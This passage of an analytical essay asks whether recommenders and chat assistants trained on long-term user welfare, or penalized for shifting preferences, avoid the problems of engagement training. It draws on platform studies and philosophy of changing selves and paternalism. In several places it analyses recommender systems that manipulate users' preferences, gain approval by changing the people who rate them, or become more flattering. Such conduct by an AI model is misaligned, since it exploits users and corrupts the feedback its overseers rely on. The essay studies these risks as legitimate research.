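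The team's proxies reward more than extra scrolling. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted sustained use, while light browsing across many subjects predicted the opposite once the team controlled for how much each person had seen. The system also penalizes items that people open and abandon within a second. Still, the team justifies these proxies by linking deeper actions to longer sessions, longer sessions to quicker returns, and quicker returns to retention, and none of these links concerns how people's lives are going. People whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than the rest, a link that the researchers describe as observational.

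The best argument for retention is that it catches some harms that shorter measures miss. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed many of its quality filters for a random group of users, they were slightly more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

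In both cases, though, the harm showed up because it drove people away. Retention can't be used to detect harm that keeps people coming back. Optimizing for retention also penalizes some kinds of help, since a user who makes up with their partner has less reason to ask a chat assistant about the relationship every evening.

### When satisfaction means length of use

Papers on "long-term user satisfaction" often measure something even narrower. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) presents LERL, a system in which a language model picks varied categories of content and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning, picks items within them. The paper tests LERL on simulated users and measures satisfaction by the number of recommendation rounds in a session, capped at 20, and the session's total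 click-based reward.

On one of the two datasets, LERL earned less reward per round than the best rival (0.64 against 0.80). Its total reward was higher (10.5 against 8.8) only because its sessions lasted longer (16.4 rounds against 11.0). LERL also benefited from the simulator's design, since simulated users left sooner if consecutive lists repeated a category, which LERL was designed to avoid.

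The researchers' aim was reasonable, since people do get bored of repetition and testing on real users is expensive. They also note that a higher reward per round doesn't necessarily mean greater long-term satisfaction. But the same doubt applies to longer sessions, and 20 rounds within one session is still a short period, when long-term training is supposed to look beyond a single session.

### Asking people about the content

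Surveys let users report what their clicks don't reveal. Facebook asks a random sample of people watching Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. In January 2026, Meta described a model that learns from these answers to predict how users who weren't surveyed would have responded. Facebook's earlier rules of thumb were right 48.3% of the time when they classed a video as a match, and the new model is right 63.2% of the time. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

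This improves on guessing from watch time, though more than a third of the videos the model identifies as matches are not. A larger problem is that the question is about the user's current interests. If Facebook asked the user of the two-topic feed this question at the start and again after 60 sessions of crash-diet content, the user would give higher ratings the second time, and a feed trained on those ratings would receive more reward for having caused the drift. Training on this survey is therefore close to training on real-time reward, with ratings instead of clicks.

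Another team at Meta asked people whether they intended to come back for similar content. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the answers predicted whether users returned the next day better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did. Adding predicted answers to a ranking system improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day experiment. The outcome predicted is a next-day visit, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value". Because the researchers validated the question partly by how well it predicts return visits, the answers are an early indicator of retention and can't serve as an independent check on it. The question also can't distinguish people who value the content from people who can't stop watching, since both would truthfully answer yes.

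Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Participants in the 2024 workshop had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. One platform said its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers lined up with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly served to justify a decision the company had already made.

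Surveys can still be useful. A 15-day Facebook test in 2020 ranked political posts partly by whether users would say the posts were worth their time, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

### What people say they want

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It defines long-term value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and treats what they state directly through settings and controls as the best evidence of those preferences. Where few people use the controls, platforms may survey a sample and predict everyone else's answers. Successful engagement isn't sufficient evidence under this guidance, so Pinterest's revisits would need support from something users had said. Facebook's interest survey comes closer to the standard because people answer it explicitly, but they are rating the last video rather than stating what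 they want over the next year.

A problem with controls is that few people use them. On most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop, a few percent of users at most adjusted their ranking controls. According to a 2021 Meta document later disclosed in a court case, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn this setting on, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. A system trained to respect such settings would therefore follow the default for nearly everyone. Some people also use controls to influence what others see, for instance by reporting posts they disagree with.

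Deliberate statements can also come from a changed person, such as Bob after his conversion. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests checking for this by having outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control. Those surveys would identify someone who watches trashy television every night and wishes they didn't, but they would miss Bob because he has no regrets.

### Measuring how people fare

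The most direct way to measure welfare is to ask people how they are. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. A browser extension reordered, added or replaced posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five algorithms meant to reduce hostility or inform people. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. Participants reported their well-being by saying how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

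| Outcome, averaged over the five algorithms | Change relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Polarization (feelings towards one's own party compared with the other) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Well-being | −0.003 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
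| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The fall in polarization includes a narrowing of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compare to undoing about two and a half years of the American trend. The change in well-being is indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough that an average effect much larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People reported slightly worse experiences, meaning fewer useful or meaningful moments, or more upsetting ones.

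The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform adopting these algorithms would see larger effects. It reasons that the experiment's browser extension couldn't reach phones, that less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and that politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

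One of the five algorithms replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Its users liked, shared and otherwise engaged with posts more often (by about 11%), but their reported experiences worsened by 0.064 standard deviations. A company would therefore have kept this algorithm if it trained on engagement and dropped it if it trained on reported experience. The users' well-being scores didn't support either decision.

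For chat assistants, the closest evidence comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did about 60% of the hobby group. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being, by 0.09. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

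So advice can change what people do without improving how they feel. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of chat is better than none. It also used a model from May 2024, and current assistants may well give better advice.

The study also shows how a company could misread its own data. At the follow-up, people who followed the advice on their problems had improved 0.11 more than people who didn't. A company with only those records might credit the advice and train its assistant to get more users to follow it. But people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved 0.17 more than those who didn't. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better. In an exploratory analysis, users were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more, so training on compliance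 might also have encouraged flattery.

Ratings of the adviser are no more reliable. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The unchanged donations don't show whether anyone was better off, but they suggest that a company could raise its assistant's ratings a good deal without changing what users do.

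### How much data a training signal would need

The effects in these studies are small, and detecting small effects takes a great many people. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, provide a useful yardstick. For a five-day study of relationship advice from AI, they calculated that 380 people in each group would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so for an effect of d standard deviations it is roughly

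380 × (0.30 / d)².

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 standard deviations | 380 |
| 0.05, more than most ranking changes achieve on broad outcomes | about 13,700 |
| 0.03, close to the polarization effect over six months | 38,000 |
| One day's share of that 0.03, if 180 days contribute equally | about 1.2 billion |

Researchers need fewer people if they compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, as Stray and colleagues did. But even if this cut the number in the last row a hundredfold, 12 million people per group would still have to answer a survey to evaluate one day of one feed, which is impractical. Companies therefore use return visits, which they can record for everyone without asking.

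Measurements inside companies have also found small effects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote meaningful interactions, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of them were in each group, the survey should have detected an effect as small as about 0.026 standard deviations. The result could mean that feeds matter little to most people's happiness, or that averaging hides a large effect on a few people.

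Answers to narrower questions change more readily. Instagram found that hiding likes reduced the share of people reporting harmful comparisons with others by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. A follow-up about eating and dieting would probably show a problem for the user whose feed has filled with crash diets long before a question about cheerfulness did. But designers have to know which harm to ask about.

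If a value model could predict later well-being from early signs, developers would need the large surveys only to check its predictions, though they would have to repeat the checks as the system changed. But familiarity alone can produce some of these signs. Akbulut and colleagues found that how competent and useful people thought an assistant was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it tailored its advice to them.

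### Noise, privacy and missing answers

The objection that long-term measures are too noisy has the most data behind it, and the figures above mostly support it. Training on well-being reply by reply looks hopeless for now. Comparing whole versions of a product could still work, though it takes tens of thousands of people, time and money. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment. A platform would spend much less because it already has the users.

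Missing answers are a more serious problem than noise because surveying more users doesn't correct for them. Suppose 10% of an app's users score 40 on a well-being scale, the rest score 70, and everyone is equally likely to reply. The average is 67. A new version then doubles the unhappy group to 20%, but these users reply a fifth as often as the others, perhaps because they rarely open the app. The true average falls to 64, while the survey average rises to nearly 69. A system trained to raise the survey average would therefore be rewarded for making some users so unhappy that they stop using the app.

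Meta weights the answers to its Reels survey to correct for people who don't reply. This works for differences the company can see, such as age or how often someone visits, but it can't correct for unhappiness, which doesn't appear in the logs. A better remedy is to keep surveying people even if they leave the platform, and to pay them for their time. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, only 53% completed a later survey, although the researchers found no sign that the changed feeds had affected who replied.

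Privacy is harder to quantify. Luettgau and colleagues gave questionnaires about depression and anxiety to people who had agreed to take part in a study. To train an assistant on such answers, a company would have to link them to each user's private conversations, possibly for months. Comparing two versions of a product is much less intrusive, because the company needs only the average score in each group and doesn't have to read anyone's chats.

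Anderson and colleagues reply to such objections that today's proxies also shape people and go unaudited, and they seem to be right on the facts. The 2024 workshop report says that much industrial practice remains private, and that companies have published little about using broad surveys to steer ranking towards well-being. Meta and Pinterest report the success of their recent systems in terms of ratings, engagement and return visits. If companies decline to measure welfare because the measures are noisy, these proxies will continue to guide their systems.

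But the reply supports measuring welfare more strongly than training on it. An audit needs far fewer people and far less private data than a training signal does. It also stays trustworthy for longer, because the system isn't rewarded for raising the audit score. However, if a company keeps discarding versions that fail the audit and building on those that pass, it is running a slow form of the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. After enough rounds, it may end up with systems that are good at getting users to say they are content.

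## Whether penalizing preference change favours the status quo

A penalty on preference change needs only a baseline, not a measure of welfare, which seems an advantage because welfare is so hard to measure. But if two plans earn the same engagement and only one moves the user away from the baseline, the penalized system chooses the other, even if the move would have been good for the user. Critics can object that the penalty treats the user's present or natural path as better than the alternatives, and that nobody has argued that it is.

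Education, therapy and unfamiliar art change what people want, and people value them partly for that reason. Suppose a listener rates pop songs at 4 and opera at 1, and would keep those ratings under random recommendations. A few weeks of opera would raise their rating of it to 9. The equal-weight penalty would then add the current, initial and natural-path scores for each genre, giving opera 9 + 1 + 1 = 11 and pop 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the system would go back to playing pop.

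The same penalty let a slight interest in crash diets grow to 82%, because the user already leaned that way at the start. It therefore discourages acquired tastes more than cravings, although acquired tastes are often what a teacher hopes to pass on. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues expect that a therapy chatbot trained only on the client's starting preferences would encourage unhealthy thought patterns that the client endorsed at first, even if the client was going to question them later.

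Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the penalty, knew about this risk. In their 2022 paper, they say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. In their 2024 paper, they warn that conservative objectives risk "privileging inaction".

### Moving the preference the other way

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

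Bostrom and Ord wrote about raising human intelligence, but their test can be applied to the two-topic feed:

1. Ask whether it would be bad to move the user's interest in topic A from 52% to 82%.
2. If so, ask whether it would be good to move it the other way, to 22%.
3. If that would also be bad, ask why 52% is better than the points on either side.
4. If nobody can explain this, suspect status quo bias.

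The reasoning is that when something can take a wide range of values, only a few are likely to be better than all the values close to them. It would be a coincidence if the user's current level of interest were one of those few, particularly if it is 52% because of what a sibling used to watch.

Someone who objects to a feed full of crash diets can easily pass the test by saying that 22% would be an improvement. But that person objects to crash diets rather than to change itself, so a penalty on crash-diet items would suit the objection better than a penalty on leaving 52%.

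A second version, the double reversal test, separates two meanings of "status quo". Suppose a user enjoys articles up to 20 minutes long. A new game on their phone would reduce that limit to 15 minutes, but an assistant keeps it at 20 by recommending slightly longer articles each week. The user later deletes the game, and the limit starts rising towards 25. Hardly anyone would want the assistant to push it back down to 20. But if 25 is a good outcome, there is a strong case that the assistant should have aimed for it even without the game.

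In this example, the status quo can mean either the present value of 20 minutes or whatever happens if the assistant does nothing. The 2022 paper uses both as safe paths. A penalty based on starting preferences penalizes the rise to 25. A penalty based on the natural path already penalizes the assistant for keeping the figure at 20, because it would have fallen to 15 without the assistant. Bostrom and Ord speculate that people's preference for "the natural" may partly come from status quo bias, which should worry designers who use a natural path as their standard.

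The test applies only to things that vary by degrees, and many changes of taste, such as from jazz to opera, have no obvious opposite. It also gives a less definite answer about large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a point worth staying at. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

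### Reasons to stay put

Bostrom and Ord expect some defences of the status quo to succeed, such as the argument that the present value is already well adapted. For example, evolution would probably have corrected a human heart that was the wrong size for the body. A defender of the penalty could similarly argue that people adjust their tastes to their lives by trial and error.

But the limits that Bostrom and Ord place on the evolutionary argument apply here too. Circumstances change, and trial and error may never have reached the better option. The process may also have selected for something other than a good life, as evolution selects for reproduction. Years of advertising, or an earlier feed, may have shaped a person's tastes.

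Another defence is that the transition itself can be disruptive. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching might not be worth the disruption. A cyclist who loses interest in cycling may also lose a circle of friends and be left with an expensive bicycle. Bostrom and Ord reply that people easily overstate this disruption, which happens once, while the benefits of a change can be permanent.

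This defence supports a different penalty from the one in the 2022 paper. A transition cost justifies a single penalty when the user changes. The paper's penalty sums the distance D over every step, so it continues for years after a listener has come to love opera.

Risk is a better reason to favour the status quo. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change may also turn out better than expected. The expected losses must outweigh the expected gains. A recommender chooses the direction of the change, which is a specific reason to expect losses.

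If a system gains from making users easier to satisfy, it will shift their preferences in some directions more than others. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may favour tastes for which there is plenty of content, or strong tastes, because they can produce more engagement than mild ones. In their simulation, the far-sighted recommender moved users to the point where they chose most predictably. These advantages to the system are no reason to think the user's life would go better. A more capable optimizer would be better at finding such directions, so this defence gets stronger as systems improve.

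It also passes the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord discuss the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents more control over what their children are like. They note that Sandel's view may pass the test, since he seems to think parents should have less control than they already do. Someone who thinks recommenders should have less influence over their users than they already do isn't defending the status quo either.

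### Preferences formed around poor options

The most serious challenge to the idea that existing preferences deserve protection comes from work on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was interested in cases where people adjust their preferences without intending to, rather than deliberately trying to change their own character.

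In a more troubling example from Martha Nussbaum, women in a poor area of rural India were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it because they had known nothing else. After a government programme raised their awareness, they began to demand clean water and better services. Measured against their initial preferences, this was a large shift. The natural path of their preferences would probably have been no better as a baseline, because without the programme their options would have stayed the same.

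An AI careers adviser could face a milder version of this. A user might say they have no interest in university because nobody they know has ever gone. A penalty would count against the adviser for getting the user interested, even if the user lacked interest only because they had never had the chance.

Adaptive preferences also have defenders, such as Donald Bruckner, who argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing. He judges a preference by the person's own appraisal of it. Someone who couldn't become a dancer, took up teaching and now prefers it may look back and endorse that preference. There seems to be nothing wrong with it, even though it formed after dancing was ruled out.

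*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* takes a less favourable view of some cases where people change what the reasons for their preference mean. Suppose someone wanted a job because the work was interesting, failed to get it, and now calls a dull job interesting because it is never stressful. They give the same reason as before, but they have changed what they mean by "interesting".

Bruckner's test fits ordinary disappointments better than severe deprivation, since the women in Nussbaum's example might have endorsed their preferences too. He admits that some kinds of reflection shouldn't count, and that requiring full information about every alternative would demand too much. His defence doesn't help the penalty much, because it protects preferences that people endorse on reflection, and a system that infers preferences from clicks protects whatever explains the clicks, whether or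 not people endorse it.

### Which self should judge

If starting preferences have no special authority, designers could ask the user to judge a change afterwards, though the change may also have altered the user's judgement. Philosophers have studied this problem in people's decisions about their own lives.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, connects moral claims to the view that identity over time consists of connections that can be stronger or weaker, so a person decades from now may be more like a successor than the same person. His example is a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he asks her to. If he does ask years later, it isn't obvious whether she should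 obey his younger or older self, and Alice's assistant faces the same problem when Alice asks for a burger after all.

Past desires don't always deserve such loyalty. In later work, Parfit considers someone who wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. Few people would say this person should write poems for the sake of their former self. But if past desires don't count because the person no longer has them, it is hard to see why desires they don't have yet should count.

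Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective with the theory, discussed by Parfit, that people should act on their present aims. The comparison works best on the day a user signs up, because the user's aims can change after that while the objective keeps using the old ones.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise in which a person decides by taking a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' ratings. One of the book's characters, Aneri, has to choose between conservation work and the police. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating, but if she joined, she would probably come to value conformity more and be slightly happier there than in conservation. The numbers below are invented to fit this description, and w is the weight of her future self.

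| Job | Present self's rating | Rating by the self she would become in that job | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Police | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6w |

With equal weights, the police job averages 6, so Aneri should choose conservation. She should choose police work only if her future self gets more than five sixths of the weight.

Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which also presents the book's ideas, explains why each self gets some weight in a decision. Future selves have to live with the decision, and past selves may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Pettigrew says this doesn't determine the exact weights. That leaves room for personal judgement when people decide about their own lives, but it is less reassuring when a company decides for millions of users.

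The 2022 penalty is already a weighted average of this kind, so protecting Bob from a far-sighted system requires giving the safe paths more than 45% of the weight. The penalty just gives more of the weight to the selves the system didn't shape, including one on the natural path who may never exist.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but see a difficulty with long sequences of choices. If the weights are reset at each decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that contradict each other. For example, natural Bob might give his future selves little weight, and converted Bob might then give natural Bob little weight.

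Judging a choice only by the later self's preferences works badly. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Most people would advise her to wait, even though if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

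Nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, raise the same problem. A common test of a nudge is whether people think it made them better off. Pettigrew discusses cases in which people approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. His alternative is to require their approval both before and after the nudge. Giving every version of the user a veto extends that idea to a whole policy.

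However, approval beforehand is difficult for people who are trying to acquire values they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. The student has a reason to listen but can't yet fully appreciate it, because that would require the love of music that the class is meant to produce. Carroll and colleagues group Callard with philosophers who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self. That view fits a one-time decision better than aspiration, which Callard treats as a gradual and rational kind of learning.

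Aspiration is harder to protect than the wish to enjoy mushrooms in Ashton and Franklin's example, because an aspiring person may not know what to ask for. Pettigrew's character Giang, who takes everything seriously and would like to be a little more frivolous, can at least point to his friend Gail as a model. The music student may be unable to describe the goal at all, and a system that learns from clicks would treat skipping half the symphonies as dislike.

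### Caution about the cause

Defenders of the penalty can accept much of this. Their best answer is that the penalty is a precaution about what causes a change, not a judgment about whether the new preferences are better or worse. Teachers, friends and novels can go on changing people, and the penalty restrains only a system that has an incentive to push preferences in a particular direction. Dropping the penalty wouldn't be neutral either. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary engagement objectives implicitly set the penalty for preference shifts at zero. They present their penalty as a way to handle uncertainty about the right amount, with weights that designers can adjust.

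If the penalty is about causes, it should treat the same taste differently depending on where it came from. Suppose the listener now rates opera at 9. The table compares what the system would play under three objectives, counting only the next song. The middle column's objective has the same total penalty weight as the equal-weight penalty, but puts all of it on starting preferences. The path-specific objective holds the listener's preferences fixed at their current values.

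| Source of the love of opera | Equal-weight penalty | Penalty based only on starting preferences | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | Opera, 19 to 12 | Pop, 12 to 11 | Opera, 9 to 4 |
| The system | Pop, 12 to 11 | Pop, 12 to 11 | Opera, 9 to 4 |

The equal-weight penalty depends on what caused the change, because a listener who learned to love opera from a friend would have done so on the natural path too. The penalty based on starting preferences steers the listener back to pop regardless of who introduced them to opera. Caution about causes can't explain that, so the objection that penalizing preference change favours the status quo succeeds against this version.

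Even the equal-weight penalty goes further than the answer from caution justifies. Distrust of the system's influence is a good reason not to reward it for creating a taste, but a weaker reason to have it work against a taste that the listener already has and may be glad of. The path-specific objective fits the answer better because it gives the system no credit for creating the taste and no reason to undo it. For the same reason, though, it does nothing to help converted Bob recover.

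The path-specific objective also leaves people's preferences unchanged in many cases. It would never introduce a bored listener to opera, because opera scores 1 and pop scores 4. But if two songs suited the listener equally well today and one of them would lead the listener to love opera, this objective would score them equally, whereas a penalty on preference change itself would favour the other song.

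Lowering the weight on the safe paths helps in some cases. If the two safe paths together get half the weight instead of two thirds, opera scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 against pop's 4, so the listener can keep the new taste. A weight of one half is also enough to stop a far-sighted system from converting natural Bob.

But no weight gives the right answer for both Bob and Diana. Their numbers are identical, so a far-sighted system with less than 45% of the weight on the safe paths converts Bob and gets Diana exercising, and one with more than 45% does neither. Lowering the weight makes the system favour the baseline less, but doesn't help it distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. That would require information that neither objective includes, such as whether Diana had asked for the nudge.

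## Whether either remedy is paternalistic

If Diana had asked her AI trainer to push her to exercise, few people would object. Without that request, the same push might seem paternalistic, because the trainer would be overriding her wishes for her own good. Critics can object to both remedies on these grounds, since either may lead a system to withhold something a user now wants. A system trained with a preference penalty may do so because an earlier or hypothetical version of that user wouldn't have wanted it, and one trained on long-term outcomes because people who received it scored worse on a well-being scale afterward.

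### What makes an act paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, if:

- **Interference:** the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- **No consent:** the other person hasn't consented to it.
- **Benevolence:** the only reason for the act is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

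With an AI system, the designers are the people acting. The table shows how the conditions apply to both remedies and to ordinary engagement training, which uses neither remedy.

| Training | Interference | No consent | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on preference shifts | Slight if users can still find the content themselves | Yes, unless users asked for it | Partly, since designers may simply distrust their own system |
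| Long-term outcomes | Slight if users can still find the content themselves | Yes, unless users asked for it | Yes |
| Engagement | Slight if users can still find the content themselves | Usually yes | No, the company does it for revenue |

Interference is the hardest condition to apply. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include lying and withholding information a person has a right to. He is less sure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. A feed that stops recommending crash diets but still lets users search for them interferes less than the wife does. An assistant that pretends not to know about a diet when a user asks is much closer to the clear cases.

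The penalty only partly fits the idea that paternalism means acting for someone's own good. Designers who stop their system from cultivating tastes are restraining themselves, like a salesman who gives up high-pressure tactics, and they needn't claim to know what is good for anyone. But the equal-weight penalty can also steer a listener who has come to love opera back to pop, and then the designers are overriding the listener's current taste in favour of an earlier one.

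Long-term training is meant to benefit users, so whether it is paternalistic depends on whose goals it serves. Dworkin calls paternalists "weak" if they interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends, and "strong" if they also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Suppose a user wants to lose weight, and the follow-up checks whether the weight stays off. Steering that user away from crash diets is weak paternalism at most. But if the follow-up tracks cheerfulness, and the user is a novelist who accepts two miserable years to write a book, steering them away from writing is strong paternalism.

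A company that uses neither remedy and trains on engagement isn't paternalistic by this definition, because it isn't trying to benefit its users. That is a poor defence, because its users are no freer from influence. Its feed still selects what they see and changes what they like. Defenders of nudges argue that every arrangement of options makes some choices more likely than others, and that even a cafeteria manager who places food at random influences what people eat.

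Paternalism may also be justified. One argument in the entry is that restricting someone's autonomy now can protect it later, as when John Stuart Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery. This argument is stronger for limiting a feed that people can't stop using than for limiting one that gives them eccentric tastes. Mill also thought that anyone who would interfere with a competent adult had the burden of proof, but that for a child the burden fell on those who resisted interference. By that standard, a video service needs less justification for protecting a 10-year-old than a 30-year-old.

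### When the judge is a product of the nudge

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, proposed that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives some easy cases. In one, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. Luke wanted the result before anyone nudged him, so his later gratitude is good evidence that the messages helped.

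Mary's case is harder. Her employer or insurer enrols her automatically in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the default were instead an expensive plan with better coverage, she would prefer that one. She judges herself better off either way. Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't settle which default is better, and suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. He argues that the standard is still useful because it rules out some nudges, such as one that steers a cafeteria customer towards a salad she ends up disliking.

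In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with whatever they chose. In a 2019 paper, they raised the more troubling possibility that people approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

This is a serious problem for long-term surveys. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users say they would welcome a strong interest in crash diets. After 60 sessions, 80 of the 100 have that interest and say they are glad. A company that surveys users only at the end records 80% approval, although at least 60 of those 80 would not have welcomed the change beforehand. Anonymous surveys or better-worded questions wouldn't help, because everyone is answering sincerely. If the company trains the system on these answers, it rewards the system for changing the preferences of the users who rate it.

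### Asking before and after

Counting only the people who approved at both times would bring that 80% down to 20% or less. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) shows that even approval at both times isn't always enough. In one example, a person deciding whether to adopt a child rates each possible life as follows.

| When the person rates them | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
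|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so at both times they would approve of a government nudge to adopt. But they would end up with a life they rate at 12, when they could have kept one they rate at 120. The rule that gives every version of the user a veto has the same weakness, because it compares each version's ratings only with that version's ratings of the alternative.

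Pettigrew proposes judging nudges by his weighted average of the scores that a person's selves give each option, with weights the person sets. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, so the nudge toward adopting is not legitimate. A legitimate nudge has to pass this kind of test both before and after it happens.

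Because the weights are the user's own, this test can distinguish Bob from Diana, which no penalty weight could do. If we treat their earlier scores as ratings of whole lives, and w is the weight each gives to the self they would become, then before the change, becoming that self is worth −100(1 − w) + 100w and staying as they are is worth 10. So the change passes the first half of the test only if w is above 0.55. Diana may give her energetic self that much weight because she feels it is the real her, while Bob may give his future self less because he doesn't recognize himself in a conspiracy theorist at all. Pettigrew adds that people owe no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent.

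However, the test is vulnerable to systems that make people extremely enthusiastic. In a companion example, the person rates a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With a quarter of the weight on the future self, adopting scores 38, so Pettigrew considers the nudge legitimate. Any weight above one thirtieth would favour adopting. That may be acceptable for parenthood, but a system that could produce very intense preferences would pass with hardly any weight on the future self.

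Many people have also never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew notes that this already complicates nudges towards saving for a pension. An assistant could help users decide, but it would then be influencing the weights that determine whether its influence is legitimate.

### Alice and the fast food

Another approach is to consult people's wishes about their own wishes, often called second-order preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea famous, and Sunstein uses a version in which each person is both a planner and a doer. For example, Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets lead him to quit, and he is glad. The warnings override what he wants as a doer, but as a planner he approves of them both before and after he quits.

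Such cases are probably common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, 70% said they did and 22% said they didn't. He describes this as a preliminary test.

Alice, from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, resembles Ted at first. Having asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, she later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is withholding what she wants now, but she consented to this in advance. If it complies, it respects her present choice but abandons her plan. Her second message could mean at least three things:

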